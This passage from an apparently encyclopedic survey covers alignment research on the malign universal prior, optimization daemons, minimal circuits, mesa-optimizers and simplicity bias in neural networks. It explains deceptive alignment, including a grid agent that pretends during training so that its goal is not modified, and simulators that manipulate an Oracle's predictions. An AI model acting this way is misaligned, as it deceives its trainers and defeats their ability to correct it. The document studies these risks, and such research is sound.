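The honest program could in principle gain the same advantage if it contained an instruction to consider only important data. Christiano expected that instruction to be long, because it would have to define the universal prior inside one of the prior's own programs. The inhabitants work out the definition for themselves, which takes computation but does not lengthen their program.

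### Clarifications by Mikulik and Xu

Many readers found the post hard to follow, and LessWrong now groups their attempts to restate or refute it under the heading *malign prior arguments*. In 2018 Vladimir Mikulik reduced the argument to the premise that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to produce the string is shorter than the program that would naturally generate it. If so, the simulation program supplies most of that string's probability. Mikulik found it very plausible that such strings exist but doubted that most strings are like this. He also wondered why any reasoner would manipulate the true prior, since hardly anyone would act on it and there might be nothing to gain.

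A reader of Mikulik's version objected that if the inhabitants need billions of years to prepare, the program has to specify when to start reading, and a precise late date takes many bits. The program could instead wait for a short signal that would never occur naturally and start printing when it appears, so the inhabitants can take as long as they like. The honest program has a similar problem, since it must wait until someone switches the camera on.

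Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains why a roundabout program can be the shortest. Xu invented a programming language called python^10, in which people must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times in a row, so the command "print" takes 50 letters. Python also has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is to type "exec" and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If "exec" had a security flaw, nearly every shortest program would have it too. Similarly, the shortest description of our data might work by simulating someone else's universe.

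Xu's main example is predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Programs for the larger simulations can be shorter. In a rough calculation from 2022, Charlie Steiner compared the roughly 10^16 bits a person takes in over 80 years, at 10 million bits a second, with the Earth's roughly 10^51 electrons. A program that listed the state of each electron would be vastly longer than the data it was meant to explain, but one that started from simple laws and let the Earth form could be short.

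Xu used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with inhabitants. He allowed six bytes for the rules, eight for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and two for reading out a cell, or 16 bytes in total. To be safe, he widened the estimate to between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The eight bytes are a guess, since nobody has shown that so small a pattern leads to intelligent life. The six bytes come from the most favorable language he found, and the same rules take 96 bytes in another language. Xu defended this choice by arguing that manipulators would concentrate on people whose version of the prior favors the manipulators. But the two languages differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which is far more than the 20 bits that decided the example above.

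He compared his 16 bytes with the megabyte or more he thought it would take to describe a situation in which someone makes an important decision with a particular version of the prior. By these estimates, the manipulators' universe accounts for a small part of the total length. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the honest program has to describe the same situation, and only the difference in length between the two programs affects the odds.

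Xu also replied to the objection that a program which predicts correctly and then starts lying must be longer than one that never lies. He said the program doesn't need to contain the lie, because its inhabitants decide on it themselves. Another objection was that civilizations with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answered that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest interested civilization may dominate any given decision.

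### Michael Cohen's objections

Michael Cohen, a researcher who has worked with Hutter, replied to Christiano's post about five years after it appeared. He described a Turing machine that computes a universe on its working tapes and prints on a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so what it prints there cannot affect the universe. For every machine that prints 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine prints 0. In one of his examples, the output rule has 80 entries, each of which can print 0, print 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and studying physics would not help the universe's inhabitants find the right one.

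Christiano replied that a civilization only has to hit the right output rule more often than the engineers who built the camera, who weren't trying at all, even if it can't identify the rule with confidence. Very few output rules read the magnetized spots on one hard drive as it moves through space. A civilization that wants its message read can write it in clumps of matter the size of stars, encode it in the most energetic collisions in the universe, or build a quadrillion cameras. If it guesses the rule wrong, the resulting program's output doesn't match the data, and the predictor discards the program. This answers Cohen's point about the output tape, because a difficulty that applies to both programs doesn't change their relative odds.

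They also disagreed about whether a civilization would randomize its decision to make the attempt. Christiano said that it could use fewer resources on average by making the attempt with a probability of 1%, which adds about 7 bits. Cohen objected that rational agents don't work this way, because someone who buys a pair of shoes with a probability of 1% pays 1% of the price on average but also gets the shoes only 1% of the time. Christiano answered that influence over a prediction doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. If the manipulators outweigh the honest program by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9% of the prediction. If they halve their probability of acting, the odds fall to 500 to 1 and they still control 99.8%.

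Cohen's most serious objection was that a program could get the anthropic discount without any inhabitants, through a direct instruction to consider only data that matter to someone's decisions. Such a program would contain no one with a motive to lie. He estimated the length of that instruction at 30 bits. For the manipulators, he estimated 18 bits for a universe with life, 18 for a program that hasn't started printing too early, 40 for a good guess at the output rule, 15 for the decision to imitate important data and 5 for the decision to lie. These add up to 96 bits, so the direct instruction would get 2^66 times as much weight in the prior.

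Christiano doubted the comparison. He argued that a program that can search whole universes for important decisions could more simply search them for some conspicuous pattern, which a civilization could build on purpose. He thought the last two items, which together amount to one civilization in a million, were surprisingly low but not indefensible. Cohen's estimate for the output rule alone ranged from 18 to 150 bits, and he later lowered his best guess for it to 25. Neither of them had a way to calculate the numbers that determine the sign of the result.

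### Can the inhabitants predict the predictor?

In this exchange Christiano clarified that he had in mind an AI that reasons about the universal prior in the abstract, as a mathematician reasons about infinite sums, and acts on its best guess. He didn't imagine anyone running all these programs. The inhabitants therefore have to predict what such an AI would conclude.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, thought that this was where the argument failed. The inhabitants live inside a computation, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. At most they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. But people who design a substitute for practical use will favor fast programs, and the inhabitants' universe is an extremely slow program. The inhabitants can therefore influence the true prior, but they can't work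 out which influence would serve them. They can study the substitutes that people might really use, but they have almost no influence on those.

Even if the substitute gave their universe some weight, a faithful simulation of its user would contain a copy of that universe, which would contain another simulation, and so on. Each level would run more slowly than the one around it, because it also has to simulate galaxies that are irrelevant to the problem. By the time the simulation reached the moment when the user reads the inhabitants' message, that moment would be far in the inhabitants' past, and they could no longer choose the message.

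A reader answered that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is considering the program's replies, yet it can play quite well if it treats both sides' moves beyond a certain depth as random.

nostalgebraist replied that some approximations fail completely however small the error. Physicists who treat air as having no viscosity at all miss the thin layer of slow air along an aircraft's wing, and they get the forces on the wing badly wrong. In Christiano's argument, the inhabitants use an approximation of the prior, which contains other beings who use a rougher approximation, and the errors may grow at every level. nostalgebraist hadn't worked out whether they do, and said so.

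The two sides also discussed reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the device answers at random. One commenter argued that inhabitants who could foresee their own message might do the opposite, so the device could give them only random answers. The reader who had defended the argument pointed out that the answers can still be informative. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with everyone's expectations, a prediction that narrows the choice to those two carries 99 bits. Both agreed that they needed a formal model, which neither had.

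It is also unclear who the victims would be. If all civilizations live in computable universes and reason equally well, one that decides to deceive others should expect similar civilizations to deceive it in return, so it might do better to leave the prior alone. Another reader suggested that the victims would have to be powerful but naively designed systems that act on the prior's predictions without checking what its hypotheses contain.

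### The simulation argument and Cole Wyeth's change of mind

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument doesn't need the universal prior. He imagines an extremely capable AI, the Oracle, that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilization and asks the Oracle whether humanity's president, looking back in ten years, will approve of going to war or of giving in to the aliens' demands. By any ordinary calculation, war would turn out better.

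The Oracle, however, has considered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. It reasons that distant civilizations could easily create millions of simulated Oracles facing the same question, so it is probably one of them. The simulators probably want to influence real Oracles. If they tend to share the aliens' values, they will show the Oracle a satisfied president when it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one when it recommends war. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will satisfy the president. A real Oracle in a real war reasons the same way, so humanity gives up territory unnecessarily.

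This argument uses the universal prior only to assign weights when the number of universes is infinite. In the finite version, the simulators win because they run many copies, while in Christiano's version they can win with a single copy that has a short description. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise identical. If he is right, a prior that penalizes long running times wouldn't be enough to protect an AI that accepts the simulation argument for other reasons.

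As a remedy, he proposed weighing each possibility by how much depends on the decision as well as by its probability. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The Oracle is a million times more likely to be in a simulation, but the real case still gets a thousand times more weight once the stakes are included, so the Oracle should advise people as if they were real. A commenter on Christiano's argument had earlier noted a problem with this kind of remedy, which is that an AI still learning what people value doesn't yet know what is at stake, and simulators could feed it false evidence about that too.

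Cole Wyeth had been skeptical for a different reason, which he described in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He thought Solomonoff induction was a correct way to form beliefs. If it concluded that it was probably in a simulation, nobody would have tricked it, and people should take that possibility equally seriously.

Conversations with other researchers at a conference persuaded Christiano that Solomonoff induction is flawed because it doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is carrying it out. Before it receives any data, the bits could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a sensor attached to a machine that makes decisions. People know that anyone who makes predictions about the world is part of it, but the honest program needs extra bits to specify this. The manipulators' program doesn't need those bits, because the manipulators target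 only decision-makers. Bensinger criticized the same boundary between agent and world in AIXI, and here it does affect a pure predictor.

Wyeth calls the manipulators' universe Adversaria and the victims' universe Predictoria, and he lists many requirements for them. Adversaria must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly soon, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have the computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't fully predict. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. The threat also fades over time, because only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, and each one that passes without interference counts against the manipulators. But the decline may take many years, and the important decisions could all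 come early. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

To Steiner's surprise, his rough estimates had favored the manipulators. He therefore accepted that the ideal prior is malign, but he didn't consider this a big deal in practice. Matolcsi also doubted that any of this would matter in the real world in the near future.

### Imitation learners

An imitation learner is an AI that predicts what a person would do next and then does it. If it used the universal prior, whoever controlled the predictions would also control the AI's actions, so Xu's example of predicting someone's typing would become a safety problem. Cohen and Hutter have argued that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, because a good imitator does roughly what the person would have done, and hardly anyone would try to wipe out humanity. They reject several opposing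 arguments, most of which involve a subroutine that hijacks the learner's behavior to pursue its own goals. They find each of these scenarios implausible.

Some of Cohen's objections to Christiano apply directly here. A civilization that wants to hijack the imitator still has to guess how a program reads its universe, and it still competes with a program that picks out important data without containing any inhabitants. But Christiano's replies apply as well, so these objections don't settle whether an imitator that really uses the universal prior could be hijacked.

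With Neel Nanda, Cohen and Hutter had earlier designed an imitator that works without identifying which of its hypotheses are malign. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the probability left over, it asks the person what to do. Suppose a benign model gives a harmful action a probability of one in a billion and a malign model gives it 99%. The imitator then takes the action at most one time in a billion, and about 99% of the time it asks. The person's answer is strong evidence against the malign model. Cohen and his colleagues proved that the questions become rare over time, and that events that would be unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely, within a bound.

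The design works only if the set includes the honest model. In the example with 280 and 300 bits, the honest program starts with a millionth of the manipulated program's weight, so the imitator needs a cutoff below one in a million. A lower cutoff admits more models, which leads to more disagreements and more questions to the person. Under Cohen's method, a manipulated prior therefore causes delay instead of wrong actions, and how much delay depends on the same unknown number of bits.

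### What carries over to systems that can be built

Christiano's original story needs unlimited computation in several places. The predictor must give weight to programs that run a universe until life evolves in it, and must weigh them exactly. The inhabitants of one of those universes must have time to study vast numbers of other civilizations. A speed prior gives such programs much less weight because they take so long to run. Suppose that simulating either universe takes 2^400 steps, or about 10^120. In the version that Filan and colleagues studied, each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of program length, so the honest and the manipulated program both get a 400-bit penalty. A shortcut that predicts equally well in 2^40 steps gets a penalty of only 40 bits, so it outweighs the honest program unless it is at least 360 bits longer.

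The shortcut isn't necessarily safe, though. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter favored a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, noting that it keeps a similar bound on total error and seemed to behave sanely. Another replied that these limits would rule out any program that simulates our universe, so the winning program would have to use some efficient method of prediction, possibly one with goals of its own. Such a method could make few errors on average and still make a deliberate one at an opportune moment. As far as the second commenter could tell, the error bound doesn't exclude this, and he offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of why it does.

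This weaker worry arises if the candidates can include a program that reasons and has goals, and if that program predicts well enough to be selected. Neither condition requires other universes or an unlimited computer. Researchers soon asked whether a penalty on circuit size would exclude such programs.

Christiano's full story is much harder to transfer to a neural network. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* extends the problem to convolutional networks, a type often used for images, if they are large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. Some setting of the weights would carry out the simulation, which establishes a version of the program claim. But a network with a fixed number of layers does far too little computation per pass for life to evolve in a simulated world, let alone for its inhabitants to do physics.

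SGD would also have to find those weights. A partial simulation of a universe predicts nothing about a camera's signal, so there is no reason to expect that small steps that each lower the loss would lead to a complete one.

An advanced AI might still reach the idea by reasoning, as Christiano had intended. One commenter argued that any realistic AI has to reason abstractly about a world too complex to simulate, and could then conclude, as the Oracle did, that it is probably inside someone's simulation. Another suggested that the AI could disregard hypotheses like this, but conceded that nobody knows how to define them formally. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post thought that systems descended from language models could reject such hypotheses by judgment, as people do, and that only a system with a hand-written module for locating itself among all possible universes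 would be vulnerable to them.

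## Mesa-optimization from minimal circuits to "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Alignment researchers first used the term "optimization daemon", and later "mesa-optimizer", for a program that reasons and acquires its own goals under selection. Between about 2016 and 2019, they extended their worry about such programs from ideal predictors to trained neural networks. Some of their arguments are about short programs and come from Solomonoff induction. Others are about evolution and the usefulness of search, and don't depend on an ideal predictor.

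### Daemons before neural networks

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list in 2003. The name "daemon" comes from Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, written in about 2016, whose main example is humans as daemons of natural selection. Selection favored DNA that made organisms reproduce, and eventually some of that DNA specified brains that could make plans. At first the brains' goals were compatible with reproduction. Then people began to share what they knew, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals stopped matching the spread of their genes.

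This example doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction or a preference for short programs. Arbital also lists several conditions, any one of which would avoid the problem. The optimization might be too weak to create a daemon, which seemed true of all AI systems at the time, or the thing being optimized might be unable to contain one. For instance, a three-layer network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon, however hard anyone optimized it. This judgment is based on what that kind of network can compute and doesn't treat the network as a small Solomonoff inductor.

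Meanwhile, people at MIRI were asking about ideal agents. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor, who said she was mostly restating Christiano's ideas, described an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may have good reason to design a rocket that reaches Neptune, but it might carry robots that serve the aliens' values. Taylor argued that an idealized agent could avoid this by taking into account everything the aliens it simulated had worked out. Twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she doubted that this holds in general, and expected even maximally efficient agents to contain daemons and use some of their resources to defend against them.

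### Christiano's question about small circuits

Christiano's *Open question* (2018) begins with someone who searches for an algorithm that made good predictions in the past and then relies on it. The search may find a daemon that predicts well only because it has realized that good predictors survive. When conditions change, the daemon may make false predictions that serve its own goals. Christiano was pretty convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, as he had argued in his post on the malign prior. He attributed the problem to "too much compute".

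The universal prior ignores running time, so it doesn't penalize a short program for running a reasoner that works out what the prior's users want predicted. In a circuit, each step of that reasoning would need its own gates, which would make the circuit larger. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a daemon, and he suspected it couldn't.

For example, suppose a circuit has a million gates, of which 950,000 make the predictions and 50,000 work out whether predicting well serves the daemon's goals. On all the training data, those 50,000 gates output "yes". Replacing them with a fixed "yes" would leave a circuit of 950,000 gates that makes the same predictions on that data, and the daemon could never decide to stop predicting well. The original was therefore not the smallest circuit.

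Christiano couldn't turn this into a proof. Nobody had a good definition of a daemon, and the daemon's reasoning might be so entangled with the predictions that no efficient procedure could separate them, as if someone had encrypted the circuit. A commenter replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, so it doesn't matter if finding it is slow.

Another commenter proposed a counterexample in which someone trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The smallest accurate predictor has to contain a copy of the opponent. If the opponent expects the later games to differ, it can play one way during training and another way afterwards, and the circuit will reproduce the change. Here the daemon is part of what the circuit has to predict, so removing it would make the predictions worse.

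The most important reply was about evolution, which Christiano had mentioned as a process with a similar problem "in a different shape". The commenter pointed out that evolution was limited by too little computation. Early humans couldn't have worked out from first principles how best to spread their genes, so they did better with direct desires for tasty food, friends and allies. A minimal circuit for reproducing in the same environment might save gates by having the same desires, and it would keep pursuing food, friends and allies in an environment where they no longer led to children.

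Christiano agreed, and the exchange led to a distinction between upstream and downstream daemons. An upstream daemon pursues something that happens to produce good performance, as hunger helped people survive. A downstream daemon performs well because it expects good performance to get it something else. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but much easier to deal with, because testing a system in a wider range of situations should expose many of them. He conceded that his argument about small circuits could plausibly apply only to downstream daemons.

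The post barely mentioned neural networks. Christiano didn't think the question about circuits mattered much in itself, because "almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong simplicity prior". His example was weight sharing. An image network may apply the same small set of weights at every position, much as a program repeats a few lines of code in a loop. This favors short descriptions in a sense, but it is very different from weighting all programs by their length.

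One commenter asked whether Christiano's idea of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) involved the universal prior. If it didn't, they would first try to understand whether and how the daemon problem transfers to such networks, starting with a concrete example. Christiano had already told the same commenter that any learning algorithm could plausibly have daemons, so it was natural to look for one that doesn't. This is a fair reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the problem transfers. He had blamed the problem in Solomonoff induction on too much computation, but an ordinary network can do only a strictly limited amount in each pass.

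### Hubinger's circuit that learns

Evan Hubinger took up Christiano's question at OpenAI, where Christiano was his mentor. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), he argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. He uses "deceptive" broadly, for any model that does well in training but generalizes harmfully.

Hubinger first gives a reason to distrust a preference for simple programs. A short program can combine a very simple goal with a search that uses enormous amounts of computation, and the simplest program that solves a hard enough task may well be of this kind. Many such programs would benefit from being selected, so they would perform well in training, but very few simple goals match what people want. In a footnote, Hubinger says this reasoning does not straightforwardly extend to real machine learning systems.

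A penalty on computation seemed promising because a deceptive program has to spend time checking whether training is over. Hubinger's counterexample is a circuit that does some machine learning of its own. The tasks are of the form "classify this image, given these labeled examples". For a few such tasks, the smallest circuit might simply store the answers. But suppose that storage takes 1,000 gates per task and a general learning procedure takes a million gates in total. The learning procedure is then smaller for any set of more than 1,000 tasks. The argument goes as follows:

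1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average first searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one big task. Each run starts inside one of the original tasks and never leaves it.
4. A circuit does well enough on the big task exactly when it does well enough on the original set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. It is therefore deceptive in one part of the big task.

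The smallest circuit uses no unnecessary gates for its search, but a fast search for a good policy may find a slow policy that has time to reason about deception. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Solving it would require a training objective that makes the circuit search only among minimal circuits.

One commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof works for any property put in place of deception, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit performs a search. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is also deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said he had described the search to make the assumptions believable.

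Another commenter was unconvinced, arguing that if the smallest circuit leaves out unnecessary computation such as deception, it should also leave out the search and go straight to the right actions. The commenter said that people use machine learning because they can't write the direct program, and that this doesn't make learning the fastest solution. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, a curve or surface with no false valleys. He said he would be surprised if anything did much better than gradient descent over a large set of these functions. The commenter accepted that a table of stored answers can't handle infinitely many inputs, but still expected a collection of very good heuristics to beat learning.

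The assumption that some task yields a deceptive policy also needs support, and Hubinger's main illustration relies on the simplicity argument for it. In that illustration, the circuit searches for simple programs, and the simplest programs are assumed to be deceptive. Anyone who rejects that claim needs another reason to expect a deceptive policy. The construction does show a gap in the fewest-gates argument, which covers the circuit but not whatever the circuit learns.

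In 2021 Christiano called this a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He still wanted to know whether a search for small circuits could itself cause deception, or whether the deception always came from some other search. If the search for small circuits is safe, penalizing computation might still work, provided the learning inside the circuit also uses such a penalty.

### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

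Three months before the post on circuits, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) systematically examined when training might produce an optimizer and what that optimizer's goal would be. Its five authors included Vladimir Mikulik, who had published his restatement of the malign prior argument in 2018, and Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. The paper thanks Christiano for comments and credits him with one of its distinctions.

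Although the same people were involved, much of the reasoning is different. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer. The optimizer was the person who searched for a design that would hold water. In machine learning, SGD is the base optimizer, and a network that does its own search is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". According to Alignment Forum's *Mesa-optimization*, earlier names were "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon". Hubinger and his co-authors wanted to replace "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made people think of networks as if they were human.

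The danger is that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. In one example from "Risks from Learned Optimization", an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks red things earns the same reward in these mazes as one that seeks doors. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. The paper calls the task of matching a mesa-optimizer's objective to the training objective the inner alignment problem.

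### How much the paper relies on simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues consider whether a network will become a mesa-optimizer, whether it will have the wrong objective, and whether it will hide that it does. In their analysis, pressure toward short descriptions makes all three more likely, while pressure to save computation has mixed effects.

| Possible outcome | Pressure toward short descriptions | Pressure to save computation | Other considerations |
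|---|---|---|---|
| The network becomes a mesa-optimizer | More likely, since a search procedure can be shorter than the answers it finds | Less likely, since training can work out useful rules in advance | Search helps in new situations, but SGD may be unable to reach it |
| Its objective is wrong | More likely, since some wrong objective is probably shorter than the right one | More likely, since pursuing a proxy takes less work | Several objectives fit the training data, and SGD may reach proxies earlier |
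| It is deceptive | More likely, since it can look up the training objective in its surroundings | Less likely, since watching for opportunities takes time | Under some conditions, pretending serves its goal |

The clearest case of reasoning from description length involves a single long maze. Listing every turn of the route takes many bits, while a general procedure for solving mazes is fairly short. A training method that selects for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one. This argument treats training as an idealized inductor. The paper cites Christiano's post on the universal prior for the idea that the shortest program may be an optimizer, but adds that this is less clear for realistic training methods.

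Their argument from diverse environments makes no use of description length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend across N situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching by itself in each situation, and it divides the rest among the situations. The best choice of x is the one that maximizes the total for each situation:

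(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. In a single situation, each bit of search in the network takes 10 bits of training effort and provides only one, so the network shouldn't search at all. With 100 situations, training without search provides 10 bits for each, while putting all the training effort into search provides 100. With these numbers, search is better whenever there are more than 10 situations.

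The result depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If the same rule of thumb works in many of them, training needs to learn it only once, and the advantage of search shrinks. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It contrasts tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, with chess and Go, where the best programs in 2019 used a hand-written search procedure. It suggests that a network trained to play chess well without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn something like it. A network that predicts people, who often make plans, might also develop machinery for planning and reuse it.

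SGD may still fail to find a search procedure that would do well. "Risks from Learned Optimization" notes that much of such a procedure might have to be in place before it improves the network's score at all, in which case no series of small improvements would lead to it. The paper doesn't assume that training, like Solomonoff induction, finds the best program wherever it lies. It also points to features that could make search easier to learn, such as memory for storing intermediate results.

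### Why the objective might be wrong

The red doors example shows that several objectives may fit the training data equally well, a problem that arises under any measure of simplicity. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that many more wrong objectives fit than right ones, so most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have a wrong one. This counting argument does not involve description length, but it depends on the assumption that the number of possible objectives indicates which ones training will produce. Critics disputed that assumption in 2024.

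Limited computation is another source of wrong objectives. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary. Training could similarly give a network a proxy to pursue so that it doesn't have to work out how each action affects the real objective. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well until it is able to scatter the dust and sweep again. In the terms used in the exchange about circuits, this robot is an upstream daemon. A penalty on computation could therefore make mesa-optimizers rarer but make the ones that do arise more likely to pursue proxies.

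The order of learning may have a similar effect. How SGD changes one part of a network depends on what the other parts already do. Predicting how sweeping affects the dust is useful immediately, but knowing how dust relates to the real objective helps only once the network can predict the effects of its own actions. The network may therefore learn a proxy first and a better objective later or not at all. This argument depends on SGD moving in small steps and has no counterpart in Solomonoff induction.

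The paper also argues from simplicity here. There are more wrong objectives than right ones, so at least one of the wrong ones is probably shorter. Early humans saw no evidence of DNA, so an inborn desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of what DNA is. Food and pain are directly connected to the senses and need much less description.

### The argument for deceptive alignment

The paper's example of deceptive alignment is an agent on a 3-by-3 grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, SGD changes its goal to A, and it gets to B once in total. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three, so it reaches B more often by pretending during training that its goal is A.

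The arithmetic doesn't depend on simplicity, but the example assumes an agent that already has the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues add that the agent's goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights, and that the agent must have a rough model of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end. The example shows that pretending makes sense for such an agent, but it gives no reason to think that SGD would produce one.

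"Risks from Learned Optimization" offers several reasons why training might favor a deceptive network, including one based on description length. A network that has the training objective as its own goal must store all of that objective. A deceptive network can store a short goal and learn the training objective from its inputs, as long as they contain the information. But a network whose goal is to do whatever the training objective turns out to be can also do this, so a preference for short descriptions wouldn't necessarily favor deception over this harmless alternative. Hubinger developed the simplicity argument further in 2022.

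During training, a capable network might learn what its trainers reward before SGD corrects its goal. Once it behaves well for strategic reasons, its goal hardly affects its outputs in training, so SGD does little to change the goal and the wrong one may remain. But a deceptive network has to use some of its computation to look for opportunities to pursue its own goal, which leaves less for the task. "Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves open how much computation this would take, and suggests the amount might be small on complex tasks.

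### What remains without the simplicity premises

If SGD had no bias toward short descriptions, there would be no reason to expect a network trained on one maze to learn a general procedure instead of the route. Some wrong objective might still be shorter than the right one, and a deceptive network might still be shorter than an honest one, but these facts would no longer help predict what training produces.

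Search would still have an advantage in varied environments, training data would still be ambiguous, and the arguments about proxies would remain. An agent that met the conditions for deceptive alignment would still gain by pretending. Most of these arguments concern what could happen, or what would follow if it did. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes its work as speculative and says that the machine learning systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

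Human beings would also remain an example of an optimization process producing optimizers with different goals. "Risks from Learned Optimization" treats the comparison with evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen, but warns that it won't survive intense scrutiny. The paper mentions one difference that bears directly on simplicity. Evolution changes DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so the DNA has to describe the brain compactly. SGD sets each weight of a network directly, so it doesn't need a compact description. If compression is part of the reason evolution produced brains that plan, SGD may be less likely to produce networks that do.

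In a 2021 interview on AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Hubinger why he put so much weight on simplicity when gradient descent selects mainly for behavior. Hubinger gave the example of a network trained on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit. A network that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow behave identically in training and differ only when someone moves the arrow. He said the inductive biases of training must therefore determine which one appears.

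This holds for any inductive bias, including one that comes from the order of learning or the random starting weights. You can show that training could go wrong in this way without assuming a bias toward simplicity, but predicting that it will go wrong requires some knowledge of SGD's actual biases. As evidence about those biases, the paper cited a finding that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without an explicit penalty on complexity.

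## Experiments on whether gradient descent favours simple functions

From 2018, a group at the University of Oxford ran experiments to test whether neural networks favour simple functions. A large network usually has far more weights than training examples, and it can even memorize random labels. It could therefore fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which would give bad answers on new data. Trained networks usually give fairly good answers, so something must make them favour a tiny minority of the functions that fit. The group argued that most of this bias comes from the way weights correspond to functions, and is present before training.

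### What networks with random weights compute

A network's parameter-function map links each setting of its weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can give the same function, and random weights will produce a function more often if it occupies more of parameter space.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this bias in a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Each input and output is 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible combinations of inputs. A function assigns an output to each combination, which gives 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers set its roughly 2,000 weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to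 10 billion times.

If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in a quintillion, but in the experiment some functions came up repeatedly. Their frequencies closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most common function should therefore turn up about once in 89 draws and the tenth most common about once in 887. The formula implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws are enough to check only about the first ten.

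Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if later parts of the string repeat earlier ones. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. They also tended to be simple by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, although the measures disagreed about some functions. The group found the same pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 small photographs, where they measured complexity by the share of photographs whose label would flip if the image changed slightly.

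A single unit shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose it multiplies seven binary inputs by seven random weights and outputs 1 if the total is positive. In one draw out of 128, all the weights are positive, and the unit outputs 1 for each of the 127 combinations of inputs that contain a 1. If a coin flip determined each output instead, the probability of getting 1 for all 127 would be 2^(−127). The unit's outputs tend to match because they depend on only seven weights, each of which affects 64 combinations.

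### The bound on how common a function can be

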